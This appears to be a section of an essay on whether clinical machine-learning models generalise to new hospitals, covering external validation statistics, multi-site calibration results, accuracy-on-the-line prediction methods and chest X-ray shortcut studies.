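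Koskinen replied in May 2024 that trust is rational only if someone can explain on request how the researchers sorted their data. Scientists can publish reasons for others to assess, but a post hoc account of a network doesn't let others check whether its choices were acceptable. Koskinen also distinguished the moral or legal responsibility that developers have from the informed responsibility that science needs. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) quotes and answers the passages where Koskinen makes these points.

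Koskinen read Peters as saying that verified reliability is enough, but Peters denies this. Although Peters rejects the demand for full transparency, he or she argues that developers must not only verify reliability but also provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to the model. Developers must also check these explanations in several ways, for example by masking the highlighted features to see whether performance falls.

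The example of the child shows that people can be responsible for something they don't understand, but not that they can predict it. A parent who will pay for any damage may not know how the child will behave at a new school. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, comes closer to the hospital's problem, arguing that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis for doing so. In a new setting, it is hard to decide whether a record built up elsewhere provides that basis.

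### What a run of successful tests establishes

External validation means testing a finished model on data from a site, population or period not used to build it. Suppose that a share p of all hospitals would see the model fail, with failure defined beforehand as, say, accuracy below 80%. If developers choose n hospitals at random, the chance that the model passes at every one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

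| Hospitals tested, all passed | Upper bound on the share that would fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even a model that passes 20 tests in a row could fail at about one hospital in seven. The calculation also assumes that each test result is correct, which requires plenty of labelled cases, and that the hospitals tested are a random sample of those where the model will be used. Developers tend to test where they have partners and good records, so they may learn little about small or rural hospitals.

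Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, distinguish the claim that a model works in a wider population that includes the original one from the claim that it works in a separate population. For example, a model built in Manchester's hospitals could be meant for all British hospitals or for patients who visit a family doctor. Success at other hospitals would be evidence for the first use but much weaker evidence for the second.

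*Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (Lasko, Strobl and Stead, 2023) defines a site as a place at a particular time, so a hospital where a model passed a test last year counts as a new site today. The paper traces failures at new sites back to 1961, when the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease failed on outside data. Retraining a model on a second hospital's records can restore its performance there, but its performance at a third can be almost random. A test can also overstate how well a model generalises, because the model may do better at an outside hospital than at its own simply because more of the patients there have an easily recognised form of the disease.

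### Six hospitals that treat the same cancer

Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, show how much the choice of test site can matter. They used records of patients who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. Their models estimated each patient's risk of the cancer returning within five years.

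They were mainly interested in calibration, or whether predicted risks match what happens. Among patients given a risk of 70%, the cancer should return in about 70%. They measured this as the average gap between predicted and observed risk. The table shows the result for models trained at Johns Hopkins Hospital on patients who had surgery without chemotherapy, 78% of whom had a recurrence within five years.

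| Test hospital | Recurrence within five years | Average gap between predicted and observed risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 75% | Below 0.10 |
| Yokohama | 76% | Below 0.10 |
| Graz | 38% | Nearly 0.35 |

The models would have looked widely usable after two external tests on different continents, but in a third their predictions would have been wrong by about 35 percentage points on average. Across all pairs of hospitals, the error tended to be larger when the two groups of patients differed more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for surgery alone and 0.74 for surgery with chemotherapy.

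This correlation is partly built in, because the measure of difference includes the outcomes. A model trained where 78% of patients had a recurrence will usually predict too many recurrences where the true figure is 38%. Each correlation is also based on 20 pairs from only five hospitals, so the pairs are not independent. But the main finding doesn't depend on the correlations. The results from Rotterdam, Yokohama and Graz are enough to show that passing two external tests doesn't guarantee passing a third.

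The study also provides little evidence on whether transparent models are better calibrated in new places, because its main comparisons average the results from a standard regression formula, single decision trees and random forests.

Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital choosing among published models should use the one developed where the average outcome was most like its own. For each of the five surgery-only groups, this rule picked the best or second-best calibrated model. But a well-calibrated model was not always useful. The Graz model was well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, but it predicted a risk of about 20% to 45% for most patients, which would hardly help a doctor decide who needs chemotherapy.

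### Predicting new accuracy from old accuracy

Some statistical methods try to forecast a model's performance without anyone looking inside it. The simplest uses the ordinary test score. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data, mostly images. On many datasets, the two were related by

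Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is a standard function that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and a and b are constants for each pair of datasets. With the invented values a = 1 and b = −0.5, models with old accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would have new accuracies of about 63%, 78% and 87%. All of them get worse, but by a predictable amount, and they keep the same order.

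The fit was often very close, explaining 99.6% of the variation for a new version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. In a standard image task, logistic regression and other older methods fell on the same line as neural networks, so once a developer knew a model's ordinary score, knowing whether the model was simple or complex added almost nothing to the forecast.

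The method did worst in the case closest to the hospital's. On slides of breast cancer tissue from a hospital not included in training, models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides scored from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

A developer needs labelled cases from the new setting to find a and b, but can then predict another model's accuracy there from its ordinary score. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) avoids the need for labels by measuring how often pairs of neural networks give the same answer. Where the accuracy line holds, agreement follows nearly the same line, so a developer can estimate a and b from unlabelled cases. This would fail if all the networks had learned the scanner tag. They would agree on every patient at both hospitals, so the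 method would predict no loss while accuracy fell from 95% to 50%.

### Where the line breaks

Later studies found more exceptions. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report cases in which models that did better on familiar data did worse on unfamiliar data. In these cases, a developer who chooses the model with the best score on familiar data will miss the ones that transfer best. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can be enough to reverse the relation. Their proof concerns linear models, so the reversal can happen even when a model's formula is readable.

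A reassuring line can also hide failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the usual relation breaks down. Invented figures show how an average can conceal such a group. Here, 20% of patients at the new hospital have a misleading cue:

| Model | Accuracy at old hospital | Other patients at new hospital | Patients with misleading cue | All patients at new hospital |
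|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| 2 | 90% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 25% | 81% |

The last column rises with the first, so the line seems to hold, but the better a model scores, the more dangerous it is for one patient in five. A search for examples that good models get wrong could turn up only examples that are difficult for any model. According to MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics*, the researchers took steps to separate the two.

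*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues more broadly that many popular test sets show the line because they leave out the harmful changes in shortcuts that they were meant to test for. If so, a close fit to the line on those test sets is not evidence that shortcuts are rare in practice.

Choosing a model for a setting nobody has data from is therefore a problem in itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods designed to make models work on unfamiliar data and found that ordinary training did as well when carefully implemented. They argue that any such method is incomplete until its designers say how to choose among the models it produces.

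### Altering the inputs

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022) propose a measure called local manifold smoothness, or neighbourhood invariance, in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*. They make several slightly altered copies of each new input, for example by erasing a patch of an image or translating a sentence into another language and back. The model's score for that input is the share of copies that receive the most common answer. If a model labels eight of ten copies "ill" and two "healthy", its score is 0.8. The model's score for the new setting is the average over all the inputs.

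Ng and colleagues expected models with steadier answers to generalise better. They tested more than 3,000 models on over 100 pairs of training and test data, covering images, product reviews and pairs of sentences, and found that steadiness correlated strongly with accuracy on unfamiliar data. Their measure of steadiness beat the alternatives in every comparison but one. It doesn't require access to the model's internal parts or use the model's confidence, which can become unreliable when the data change.

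The score by itself only ranks models. To turn it into an accuracy figure, the researchers fitted a straight line to the results of other models on the same new data, which requires labels for that data. A model that relies on a shortcut can also give very steady answers. Model B gives the same answer after any alteration that keeps the scanner tag readable, so it could score a perfect 1 at the second hospital while getting half the diagnoses wrong.

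These methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Needed from the new setting | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| External validation | Labelled cases | The finished model |
| Matching average outcomes | The average outcome | The average outcome where each candidate model was developed |
| Accuracy line | Labelled cases to fit the line | Many models tested on both kinds of data |
| Agreement line | Unlabelled cases | Several neural networks and labelled familiar data |
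| Neighbourhood invariance | Unlabelled cases for a ranking, labelled ones for an accuracy figure | A way to alter inputs without changing the right answer |

### Tests that nobody thought to run

Indicators that don't need labels from the new setting could be misleading for Model B, so direct tests are safer. But tests cover only the settings that somebody chose. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) argues that even rigorous clinical validation can't by itself prevent people from losing control of medical AI, and that explanations are the main tool for preventing this.

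The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk shows what repeated testing can miss. Suppose a team had tested it at 20 more hospitals, all of which sent these patients straight to intensive care. Few of the patients would have died at any of the hospitals, just as the model predicted. The model would have passed every test, but using it to decide whom to send home would still have been dangerous.

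London answers that the model was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake was to consider it for a decision nobody had tested. Lasko and colleagues agree that the model addressed the wrong question, but they credit the readable version with exposing the problem. London's rule would have safely kept the model out of use, but it wouldn't have identified which patients the problem affected, and a trial could not have identified them ethically.

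Inspection can also make testing more efficient. Suppose that 5% of hospitals assign scanners without regard to illness. A random sample of 20 hospitals would have about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them, and Model B would then pass every test. A developer who had read B's weights could ask hospitals how they assign scanners and test the model at one that does it differently. Similarly, studying attention heads led researchers to suspect that "@@" would disrupt Claude's line breaks, which they then tested. In both cases, it still takes a test to establish that the model fails.

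### Pneumonia and COVID-19 on chest X-rays

Two studies of chest X-rays used external tests and explanations together. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the network performed worse in Indiana, which showed that there was a problem but didn't identify the cause. The researchers then made heat maps for another network, which they had trained to recognise the hospital system an X-ray came from. These highlighted the corners of the images, including a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient.

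Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee published a similar study of COVID-19 in 2021. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. Networks trained this way were highly accurate on held-out images but much less accurate on images from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted text markers and the edges of the images. The researchers also used a second kind of network to alter X-rays until the first classified them as infected or healthy, and these alterations also changed features unrelated to the disease.

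As both papers present the evidence, the external test revealed the fault and the explanations then helped to identify its cause. That order gave the explanations an advantage, because the researchers already knew that the networks failed elsewhere and had good reason to suspect differences between hospitals. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, most of the people who had no such warning did not reject a faulty model.

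DeGrave and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers should be required to use explanations before a model reaches patients, because external tests can miss a shortcut that also works at the test hospital. For instance, if most hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a network that recognises portable X-rays will do well at nearly all of them. It will fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone. A developer who had seen the word "portable" highlighted on a heat map would know to look for such a hospital.
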